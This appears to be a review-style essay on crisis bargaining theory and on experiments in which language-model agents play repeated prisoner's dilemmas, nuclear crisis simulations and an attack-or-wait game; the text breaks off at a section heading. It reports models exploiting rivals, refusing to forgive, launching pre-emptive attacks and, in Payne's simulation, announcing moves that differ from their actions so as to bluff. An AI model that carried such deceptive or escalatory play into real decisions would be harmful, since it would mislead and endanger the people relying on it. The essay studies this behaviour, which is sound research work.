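# How language-model agents respond to one another's aggressive moves in crisis bargaining

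## What crisis bargaining is and how two sides can drive each other upward

Crisis bargaining is a dispute in which each side tries to get a better settlement by threatening or using force, while both would prefer to avoid war. Political scientists developed the idea for confrontations between states, such as the July crisis of 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the last few years, researchers have also put language models on both sides of such a dispute. Each model reads the other's moves as part of its input text before choosing its own.

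Suppose two language-model agents play the leaders of neighbouring states, A and B, which both claim a strip of land on their border. Each agent has a role, a record of events and a set of moves, and must choose a move each turn. A begins with a military exercise near the strip and announces that the exercise is routine. B's next prompt contains the announcement and the troop movements, and B puts its air defences on alert and warns A to pull back. Now A's prompt contains an alert and a warning, and A calls up its reserves. B answers by moving missiles forward. Each of these moves is an escalation, meaning that it raises the level of threat or violence. We cannot tell from the transcript alone whether A and B drove each other upward, as most readers would say, or whether each would have escalated whatever the other did.

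### What an agent receives and returns

A language model does not by itself keep a record of earlier turns of a game. An ordinary computer program runs the match. It writes a prompt, sends it to the model, reads the answer, works out the result and writes the next prompt.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses about the simplest version possible. Each period, the agent receives the rules, its identity, the period number and a history of its own earlier actions, messages and reasoning. It returns an action (attack or do nothing), a message and a private explanation of its choice. The rival never sees the explanation, and sees the message only in the version of the game that allows communication. The history does not list the rival's moves, but an agent that gets another turn can infer that nobody has attacked, because the game stops as soon as anyone does.

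*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulates a nuclear crisis in which each agent writes an assessment of the situation and its rival, forecasts the rival's next move, and states its confidence in that forecast before deciding what to do. It then chooses a public signal, which is the move it announces, and an action, which is the move it makes. The two may differ, so an agent can bluff.

These choices of format matter because an agent can react only to what its prompt contains. Payne's program lets a rival's older moves fade from the record but keeps the times the rival went far beyond what it had announced. Payne designed it this way to mimic human memory. A betrayal therefore stays in the prompt longer than a quiet turn, which could plausibly make agents more hostile, whichever model is used.

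### Why rivals who would both lose by war may still fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fail to reach a deal that would avoid war. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end in. This is true even for a state that expects to gain more from war than it loses, since it would gain still more by getting the same result without fighting.

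In the underlying model, A and B dispute a territory of size 1, and a deal gives A a share *x* and B the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and B wins everything with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, A loses *c*<sub>A</sub> and B loses *c*<sub>B</sub> from the fighting, measured on the same scale as the territory. War is therefore worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A prefers a deal to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B, which keeps 1 − *x*, prefers a deal if *x* is less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls the interval between those two values the bargaining range.

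If *p* = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of that range, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If war cost each side 0.5, B would rather hand over the whole territory than fight, and A would settle for anything above 0.1.

The result depends on three fairly mild assumptions. Both sides must know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. Neither side can enjoy gambling for its own sake. And the stake must divide finely enough for some split to fall inside the range.

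Private information is the obstacle to agreement that Fearon discusses at most length. Suppose A believes that it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A holds out for 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.6, so no deal is acceptable to both. Uncertainty about costs can also prevent agreement. Suppose A cannot tell whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A demand for 0.7 of the territory is safe in either case. A demand for 0.9 gets A more if B's costs are high, but leads to a war worth 0.5 to A if they are low. The larger demand gives A more on average whenever A thinks high costs are more likely than low ones, and A then knowingly runs a real risk of war by making it.

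A cannot settle the question by asking, because a B with high costs of war has every reason to say that they are low, and A knows this. In Fearon's model, an announcement that carries no penalty for B therefore does not change the risk of war (strictly, as long as A does not choose its demands at random). An announcement is informative only if a less determined state would not have dared to make it, and the actions that meet this condition, such as mobilising troops, are often the ones that can start a war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had already written to London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

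Commitment problems are a different obstacle because they arise even when both sides know everything. Both prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them would have a reason to break it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce an agreement, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

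Large advantages from striking first create the same trap between states. If A in the earlier example wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when it waits for B to attack, A will keep the peace only if its share is above 0.65, and B only if A's share is below 0.55. No split satisfies both, even though any split between 0.5 and 0.7 would leave both better off than attacking at the same moment. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every peaceful split. European leaders in 1914 thought the advantage was very large, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. In his account, the advantage more often narrows the range of splits both sides would accept, which makes other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome.

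A commitment problem can also arise when power shifts over time. If A is growing stronger, B knows that A will demand more later, and A cannot commit not to. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be A's chances of winning now and next period, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight both sides put on the next period relative to this one. B does best to attack at once if δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)². For a patient state the right-hand side is close to zero, so a modest expected decline in B's chances of winning can be enough. B attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, and may do so even if it does not fear an attack by A.

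Fearon's last explanation for war is indivisible stakes, which he finds less convincing than the others. Two princes cannot both sit on the throne of Spain, for example, so there may be no settlement within the bargaining range. But states can in principle get around this by paying each other, linking issues, or drawing lots. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that such cases are really commitment problems.

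None of this predicts which crises end in war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining an individual war comes close to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. If that is even roughly right, one simulated crisis that ends in a nuclear strike is weak evidence about the models that played it, and how often strikes occur over many runs is much better evidence.

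### Threats, commitments and the ladder

Much of a crisis consists of attempts to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the side that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that such a threat can still work if the other side believes it. Credibility, meaning how far a rival believes that an agent will do what it says, is hard to get. One way to get it is to give up the ability to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy keeps coming, so the enemy must decide whether to advance against troops that cannot retreat. When both sides dread a collision, the side that leaves the other with the last chance to avoid it often has the advantage.

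Schelling separates deterrence, which is threatening a rival to stop it from acting, from compellence, which is threatening a rival to make it act or give way. A side that wants to deter can set up its threat and wait, as when it lays a minefield and hopes that nothing happens. A side that wants to compel has to start something and keep it going until the rival complies, so it needs to set a deadline and say clearly how much compliance is enough. Both kinds of threat also need an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes that stopping will prevent the shot. In the invented exchange above, B's warning to pull back is compellence, but B never says how far A must pull back or what A would get in return.

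A threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), published by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences when it awarded Schelling a share of that year's economics prize, explains why. Suppose that seizing a territory unopposed is worth 4 to a state, a peaceful division is worth 3 and war is worth 0. If the chance of retaliation is above one in four, the state does better by accepting the division. Smaller risks are also easier to threaten credibly, and this is the basis of brinkmanship, in which a state raises the chance of open conflict step by step and leaves its rival room to relent. The paper also warns that if both sides make irreversible commitments that are incompatible, neither can relent and both lose.

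The best-known model of step-by-step escalation comes from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. In 1960, Kahn wrote that escalation would probably run out of control. Five years later, after the Cuban missile crisis, he presented nuclear confrontation as a ladder that governments might manage rung by rung, a change that Prospect magazine attributes to the outcome in Cuba. An escalation ladder lists possible moves in order of severity, and decision-makers face a choice at every rung before going higher, according to the publisher's summary of Kahn's *On Escalation*. Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs and six thresholds. According to a 1965 review in The Harvard Crimson, it runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a state fires everything it has.

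Kahn meant the list as an aid to thinking, as Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) stresses, and did not expect every crisis to follow it. The review adds that a state may keep escalating because it is losing at the present level and judges that staying there is riskier. This motive depends little on the rival's latest move. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) raised the more basic objection that this whole literature relied on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

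Experimenters can use the ladder to score the moves in a crisis numerically. Payne cut Kahn's list down to 30 options, extended it to include concessions and surrender, and showed the agents the verbal description of each option but not its number. The scale shows which of two moves was higher, but it is much less informative about whether a step from a warning to an alert is the same size as a step from an alert to a blockade, so averages over it need some care.

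### Firmness that stops a rival and firmness that provokes one

Schelling's tactics depend on an opponent who gives way when the threat is good enough. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, asked what happens when the opponent is frightened instead. His *War and Misperception* (1988) compares two models of conflict. In the deterrence model, the danger is that an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, perhaps because their offers of compromise looked like weakness. In the spiral model, the danger is that two states with differences they could settle see each other as threatening and rely on threats to stay safe, which confirm each other's fears.

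The two models lead to opposite advice, as MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* explain. In the deterrence model, a concession teaches the rival that pressure works, so it demands more and then dismisses the other side's warning when it is finally serious. In the spiral model, punishment makes the rival angrier or more afraid, and the punishing side concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. The notes suggest firmness when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, since it will see any concession as weakness, and conciliation when the rival thinks its claims are fair.

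This advice is sensible but hard to use, because it depends on knowing the rival's intentions. Jervis says that supporters of the two models disagree mostly about what the other state wants. He also thinks that states more often see too much hostility than too little. One of his examples is Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who argued that when in doubt about Soviet intentions the United States should build up its arms. Perle reasoned that the country would need the arms if the Soviets were aggressive, and would only have wasted money if they were peaceful. He left out the possibility that the build-up would lead a peaceful rival to arm as well.

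Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals*, a handout for another MIT course, defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself, with each side's conflict behaviour drawing out more from the other. Fearon objects that if one state arms and frightens another into starting a war the first did not want, all such accounts must also explain what stopped the two from signalling and bargaining their way out. A spiral describes how the tension rises, but it still takes private information or a commitment problem to explain why rational states don't stop it.

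### Richardson's equation, and why two rising lines do not prove a reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the mathematics of war, wrote down the simplest version of the process. In steps it reads:

next level = present level + *k* × (rival's level) − *a* × (own level) + *g*

The level can be a stock of arms or a height on the escalation ladder. *k* measures reaction, the part of a side's next move caused by its rival's last move. *a* measures restraint, the downward pressure from the burden of staying at a level, which grows as the level rises. *g* is a constant push from ambition or grievance, present even if the rival does nothing.

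In each case, both sides start at zero, with *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, and only *k* changes. The two sides are identical, so they stay level and one column per case is enough for both.

| Turn | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.3 | *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.44 | 3.31 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3.36 | 6.11 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.46 | 15.94 |
| In the long run | 2 | 5 | no limit |

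The last row gives the level at which neither side changes any further. For two identical sides, this is *g* / (*a* − *k*), which is 1 / 0.2 = 5 when *k* is 0.3. If *k* is larger than *a*, reaction is stronger than restraint and no resting point exists. Richardson described this kind of arms racing as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"* (Poast, 2021) connects this remark with Jervis's spiral model. An agent that writes out its reasoning before each move does, in a sense, stop to think, but whether that lowers *k* has to be measured.

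In the first column, *k* is zero, so neither side reacts to the other. Both still climb from zero to 2. This is shared drift, in which each side escalates for its own reasons. A researcher who plotted the two lines would see them rise together and might well mistake this for an arms race.

Longer games do not remove the problem. If *k* is again set to zero and restraint is lowered from 0.5 to 0.2, the equation gives exactly the numbers in the middle column, with no reaction in it. The runaway column can also be reproduced without reaction. A side that adds 1 each turn plus a tenth of its own present level, regardless of its rival's level, also reaches 15.94 at turn ten. When two sides are alike, the path depends only on the difference between *a* and *k*, so the path alone cannot separate them. Self-play, in which a model plays a copy of itself, comes close to this worst case if both copies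 also get the same role and starting position.

Jervis made the same point about history. Through the 1930s, the United States and Japan answered each other with ever harsher measures, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis thinks this apparent spiral mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominating China and the United States would fight rather than allow it. In Richardson's terms, *g* was large. Historians have similarly disagreed about the Seven Years' War. Some hold that Britain and France escalated a trivial quarrel into a world war, and others that control of North America was at stake from the start.

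Experimenters can hold a language model's prompt fixed, change only the rival's last move, and see whether the agent's next move changes. This is close to rerunning 1941 with a milder embargo, which historians cannot do. In the equation, if A is at zero and B is at 4, A's next level is 2.2 when *k* = 0.3. When *k* = 0 it is 1, the same as if B had stayed at zero. The cleanest way to make this comparison over a whole game is to use a scripted opponent, whose moves the experimenter fixes in advance. Because a scripted opponent does not react, this method measures only one side's reaction and cannot show what two reacting sides would do to each other.

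### The prisoner's dilemma and the order of moves

Richardson's equation doesn't include the two sides' goals. The prisoner's dilemma adds them in the simplest possible form. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or attack, and the table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are conventional, and only their ranking matters.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
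| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for each player whatever the other does, so if both choose sensibly, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by both holding back. Chupilkin gave the agents this ranking in words rather than numbers to keep them from doing arithmetic on arbitrary figures.

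Whether a crisis has these payoffs depends on whether war is worse than backing down. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a game in which two countries decide whether to mobilise over a territory. If war is the worst outcome, worse even than losing the territory without a fight, the game is Chicken, and a country that expects its rival to mobilise does best to refrain. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries mobilise, if the humiliation of giving way is worse than war. A scenario that emphasises national survival or the shame of retreat can therefore turn a model's game from Chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, and apparent aggression may then be a fair reading of the instructions.

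Repetition can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who attacks today risks losing the other's restraint tomorrow. But Fearon points out that repetition does not help the gunslingers, because the one who holds back while the other shoots does not survive to retaliate.

The order of moves also matters. In a simultaneous game, both sides choose before seeing the other's choice for that turn, so each has to act on a forecast. In an alternating game, the second player sees the first player's move and can respond to it. Payne chose simultaneous moves, arguing that alternating ones remove the uncertainty and reduce a crisis to reasoning backwards from the end. That seems too strong, because moves alternate in Fearon's model, where one state makes its grab and the other then decides whether to fight, and private information about costs still produces wars.

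The order of moves affects when a reaction can first appear. If the players alternate, the second player's first move may be a reaction. If they move simultaneously, neither can react until the second turn, so a first-turn attack can't be a response to anything the rival did. It may still be preemptive, if the agent predicts that the rival will attack and decides to strike first.

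## Retaliation and forgiveness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, an agent that is attacked in one round can respond in the next. Reactions are easiest to measure in this setting because the experimenter knows the rival's last move and the model has only two possible responses. Game theorists call holding back "cooperating" and attacking "defecting". Most of the experiments below use the payoffs given above.

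### How one mistake echoes

The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but once its rival defects, it defects for the rest of the match. Generous tit-for-tat works like tit-for-tat but occasionally cooperates after a defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, programmed a version that answers one defection in ten with cooperation.

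Suppose A and B are cooperating (C), and A defects (D) by mistake in round 2. A's move comes first in each cell.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | The same, but B forgives once | Two grim-trigger players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (A's mistake) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | D, D |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | D, D |
| 6 | D, C | C, C | D, D |
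| Points | 18, 13 | 20, 15 | 11, 11 |

In the first column, each player keeps punishing the other for the last punishment until the match ends. If B lets the mistake pass, B scores 15 points instead of 13, so forgiving benefits even the injured player here, though it would not against a rival that defects on purpose. A one-in-ten chance of forgiving helps little in a short match, because two such players would retaliate nine times on average before one of them forgave.

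If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns defecting. Both become locked into defection only if there is a second accident, by the player whose turn it is to cooperate. Payne and Alloui-Cros, however, describe the result of one accident as a "death spiral" of mutual defection.

Whether B should forgive depends on how likely it is that A's move was an accident. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) works this out for an agent whose rival's moves go wrong with probability ε. Before seeing the move, the agent believes with probability *p* that its rival means to cooperate. If it then observes a defection, the probability that the rival meant to cooperate is

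ε*p* / [ε*p* + (1 − ε)(1 − *p*)]

which is above one half whenever *p* > 1 − ε. With an error rate of 10% and *p* = 0.95, the defection was probably an accident (68%). With *p* = 0.8 it probably was not (31%). So an agent must already trust its rival a good deal in order to forgive it. Noise also wears that trust down, because the agent learns *p* from moves that include the mistakes. In simulations of such an agent playing a copy of itself, the condition for forgiving held at error rates of 5% and 10% and failed at 15%.

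### What GPT-4 did after a single defection

One of the first tests of this kind on language models, from May 2023, appears in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025). Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 and several other models play ten rounds and told them the number of rounds in advance. One scripted opponent defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in the other nine.

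GPT-4 never defected on an opponent that always cooperated, or on a copy of itself. Grim trigger plays the same way, and this differs from a general tendency to exploit others. Refusing to forgive also raised GPT-4's score. In this version of the game, defecting on a cooperator scored 10 points and cooperating with one scored 8, and GPT-4 finished with 90 points to the unforgiven opponent's 10. When the last round is known, the standard game-theoretic solution is to defect in every round, so GPT-4 may have refused to forgive simply because defecting scored more.

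GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues relabelled the options, changed the cover story and paid in dollars or coins instead of points. When they told it in advance that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. But when they added one sentence telling it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating after the same defection.

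Some other models of that period forgave more easily. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated against opponents that defected less than 30% of the time, but that Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated.

### Evolutionary tournaments with 32,000 decisions

Payne, whose nuclear simulation came later, and Alloui-Cros entered language models in tournaments against programmed strategies. Six of their seven tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten programmed strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google Gemini model. In each of five phases, the agents all played one another, playing 276 matches, and the programme then gave more copies to strategies with higher average scores per move. Before each move, a model received the rules, the history of the match and an instruction to maximise its total score.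 It then wrote a short rationale and chose its move. The models made 31,949 of these decisions across the seven tournaments.

Payne and Alloui-Cros gave each match a fixed probability of ending after every round, set at 10%, 25% or 75%, with a limit of 30 rounds. The models knew this probability. If a match ends with probability *q* after each round, a player facing grim trigger expects 3/*q* points from always cooperating and 5 + (1 − *q*)/*q* from always defecting. Cooperating therefore earns more at 10% (30 points versus 14) and at 25% (12 versus 8), while defecting earns more at 75% (5.3 versus 4). The two are equal at 50%.

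The older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, played only at 10% and 25%. GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated in about 80% of its moves at both settings, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 63% to 47%. For the newer models, Payne and Alloui-Cros also report how often each cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the "random player" tournament, they put a randomly moving agent back into the population at every phase. In the last tournament, three language models played each other, a random player and a programmed strategy that guesses its rival's type.

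| Chance of ending | Model | After both cooperated | After only the rival defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GPT-4o mini | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| 25% | GPT-4o mini | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| 75% | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 16.7% | no cases | no cases |
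| 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10%, random player | GPT-4o mini | 99.3% | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.6% |
| 10%, random player | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 6.5% |
| 10%, three models | GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| 10%, three models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| 10%, three models | Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

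Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as "strategically ruthless" and exploitative. That description fits the 75% tournament, where Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and ended with 16 of the 24 places. In the longer matches, however, it almost never broke off mutual cooperation. It stood out there for rarely making the first move back towards cooperation after either player defected, and for usually defecting again when its own defection went unpunished. "Unforgiving" seems a better word than "exploitative" for most of this behaviour.

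They also argue that cooperation hurt OpenAI's models, and the evidence again comes mainly from the 75% tournament, where GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had died out by the third phase. In the 10% tournament, it grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. In the 25% tournament, the population counts did not change. The paper's text describes GPT-3.5 Turbo as losing ground there, but the counts show two copies of it throughout.

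The 25% tournaments look stable partly because of rounding. The programme multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its relative score, then rounded to a whole number. A strategy with two copies therefore had to score about 12% above average to gain a third.

Payne and Alloui-Cros asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to sum up each agent's character from its rationales, and it described Claude as "highly cooperative, but not inflexibly so". The tournament results don't show whether Claude is flexible, because Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, played in only one tournament and so never faced a different chance of the game ending. They do support Payne and Alloui-Cros's own description of Claude as the most forgiving of the three.

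All these rates depend on which opponents a model faced. GPT-4o mini forgave 15.5% of defections in one tournament and 47.3% in another with the same chance of ending, where it mostly met other language models. The table combines very different events, such as a first defection after eight rounds of cooperation and a fifth defection in a row. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the rise in forgiveness when a random player stayed in the population as adaptation to noise, but it may also reflect the mix of opponents. They ran each tournament only once.

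Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in about 94% of its rationales, against 76% for OpenAI's models. Payne and Alloui-Cros think that a model arrives at its move by writing the rationale. In one match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated, which it hardly ever did in that tournament. This suggests that the rationale influences the move, but the same match history could produce both. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) estimates, after each sentence of a small reasoning model's reasoning, the probability the model assigns to its opponent always cooperating and the probability that the model itself will defect.

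### Newer models and the first hostile move

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested each model without a live opponent. They told the model what both players had done in the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes. The prompts differed only in that outcome, so any difference in a model's answers is a reaction to it. After a round in which only the rival had defected, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 13 of the 50 trials.

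The models differed more in how often they cooperated after a round of mutual defection. Claude did so every time, Gemini 21 times and GPT-4o never. Pal and colleagues match Claude's answers to a strategy called Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its rival defected.

Forgiver is less forgiving than its name suggests. If two Forgivers played the example above, A's mistake would set off the same alternating defections as between two tit-for-tat players, because B would punish in round 3 while A cooperated, and A would then punish B. The strategy closest to Gemini's answers, win-stay, lose-shift, also punishes the defection, but it restores cooperation because both players stop defecting at the same time. It repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1, so both players would defect in round 3 and cooperate again from round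 4. Gemini itself would take longer to return to cooperation, since it cooperated in fewer than half the trials after mutual defection.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers 25 models, several of them more recent. The rates below pool ten games, including variants of the prisoner's dilemma and games about contributing to a common fund. Most of the games had a known length of ten rounds.

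| Model | Cooperated after rival cooperated | Cooperated after rival defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% |
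| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The gap between the two columns roughly measures how much a model reacts to its opponent's moves. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano both defect almost always after a defection, but GPT-5 Nano also defects almost always after cooperation. Like the side with *k* = 0 in Richardson's equation, it is hostile regardless of what its opponent does.

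Affonso argues that forgiveness rates of 4 to 9% keep a model such as Opus from getting stuck in mutual defection. That seems doubtful in a ten-round game, since a 4.5% rate means forgiving about once in 22 chances. One of the paper's captions describes Opus as cooperating "after betrayal", but it did so in only about 8 of 179 cases. However, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played only scripted opponents in this study, including some that always defected. A model has no reason to forgive those opponents, so the low rates may understate how often these models would forgive a single lapse.

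Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently across studies, so a forgiveness rate describes a model with a particular prompt in a particular game, not a fixed trait of the model. Affonso found that it cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation. In Pal and colleagues' test, it cooperated in all 50 trials after mutual cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, whether it could see none of the history or 80 rounds of it.

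Small additions to the prompt can also greatly change how often models cooperate. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always defected. Payne and Alloui-Cros had given their models much the same goal, but those models still cooperated most of the time in long matches.

Most recent models seem to need the prospect of further rounds to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), every model tested except GPT-4o defected essentially every time when the game had a single round. The probability of another round appears to matter less. *CoopEval* (2026) found that cooperation in repeated games hardly changed with the chance of continuing, and in Pal and colleagues' test, Claude and Llama gave the same answers whether the chance of ending was 1% or 50%. This was not necessarily a mistake, since cooperating with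 a strict retaliator yields a higher payoff than defecting until the chance of ending reaches 50%.

### Noisy moves and longer reasoning

In a real crisis, a patrol may cross a border by accident. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested how such accidents affect cooperation by flipping 10% of all moves at random. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in advance rather than choosing move by move, and these were then converted into computer code. In a simulated population of 12 agents, more successful types displaced less successful ones until only one type remained.

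The figures below give the share of runs with the standard prompt that ended with only aggressive agents. In the first pair of columns, the three types started in equal numbers, so aggressive agents would take over in 33% of runs if they had no advantage or disadvantage. In the second pair, aggressive agents started with 8 of the 12 places, which raises that baseline to 67%.

| Author of the strategies | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
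|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without noise, aggressive agents did far worse than these baselines. With noise, they came close to them, especially where they began in the majority, but aggression still was not a winning strategy. This would be expected from the echo, since cooperative strategies that retaliate lose points to each other after every mistake.

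Reasoning before each move might help an agent recognise an accidental defection, but the evidence so far is mixed. In Affonso's table, turning on thinking made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less forgiving. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, forgave more than DeepSeek V3, though the two are separate models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) with non-reasoning ones and found that the rival's strategy tended to influence the reasoning models' choices more. If that holds generally, reasoning would make a model's response depend more on what its rival does, which would help against a cooperative rival and hurt against a hostile one.

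Reasoning can also lead a model to play as if it were in the standard prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs are different. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o recognised the repeated prisoner's dilemma although the prompt did not name it. When the experimenters flipped the payoffs, its rate of defection rose from 0 to 70% if it answered directly, but only to 35% if it reasoned first, because the reasoning relied on the usual logic of the game. The models' training data includes a large literature on tit-for-tat and its virtues, so good behaviour in this game may not carry over to a crisis that looks nothing like it.

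### What a game with two moves leaves out

Players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect, so the game doesn't distinguish mild retaliation from severe. A model that answers a border exercise with an alert and a model that answers it with a missile strike would both count as retaliating. The two sides also can't escalate beyond permanent mutual defection, which gives each of them 1 point per round. The tests above can therefore show whether a model retaliates, but they can't detect a spiral in which each response is larger than the last.

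A defection alone also does not show why the model chose it, because the same move punishes the rival, protects against the rival's next defection and exploits the rival if it cooperates. The agents usually have no way to threaten, apologise or explain that a move was an accident, although the sentence about mistakes that Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 suggests that an explanation could matter a lot.

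A player who mistakenly forgives a defection in these games loses a few points and can retaliate in the next round, whereas the same mistake would kill one of Fearon's gunslingers.

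## A game of attack or wait: striking first out of fear of the other side

In an experiment published in May 2026, Chupilkin put language models in the gunslingers' position. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or wait, and the first attack ends the game. The four outcomes rank as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, so attacking a peaceful rival is best and waiting while the rival attacks is worst.

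No agent in this experiment responds to an attack. Chupilkin therefore measures pre-emptive attacks, and the results cannot show whether a model would retaliate or how hard.

The experiment has four conditions. In the baseline, the prompt for the two agents states that the number of periods is unknown, although the program stops after ten. Each of the other conditions makes one change: it adds a third agent, states in the prompt that there are exactly ten periods, or lets the agents send each other public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games per condition, for a total of 320 games. Each model apparently played only copies of itself, since Chupilkin counts games by model and not by pairing, but the paper does not state this explicitly.

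### How often and how soon the models attacked

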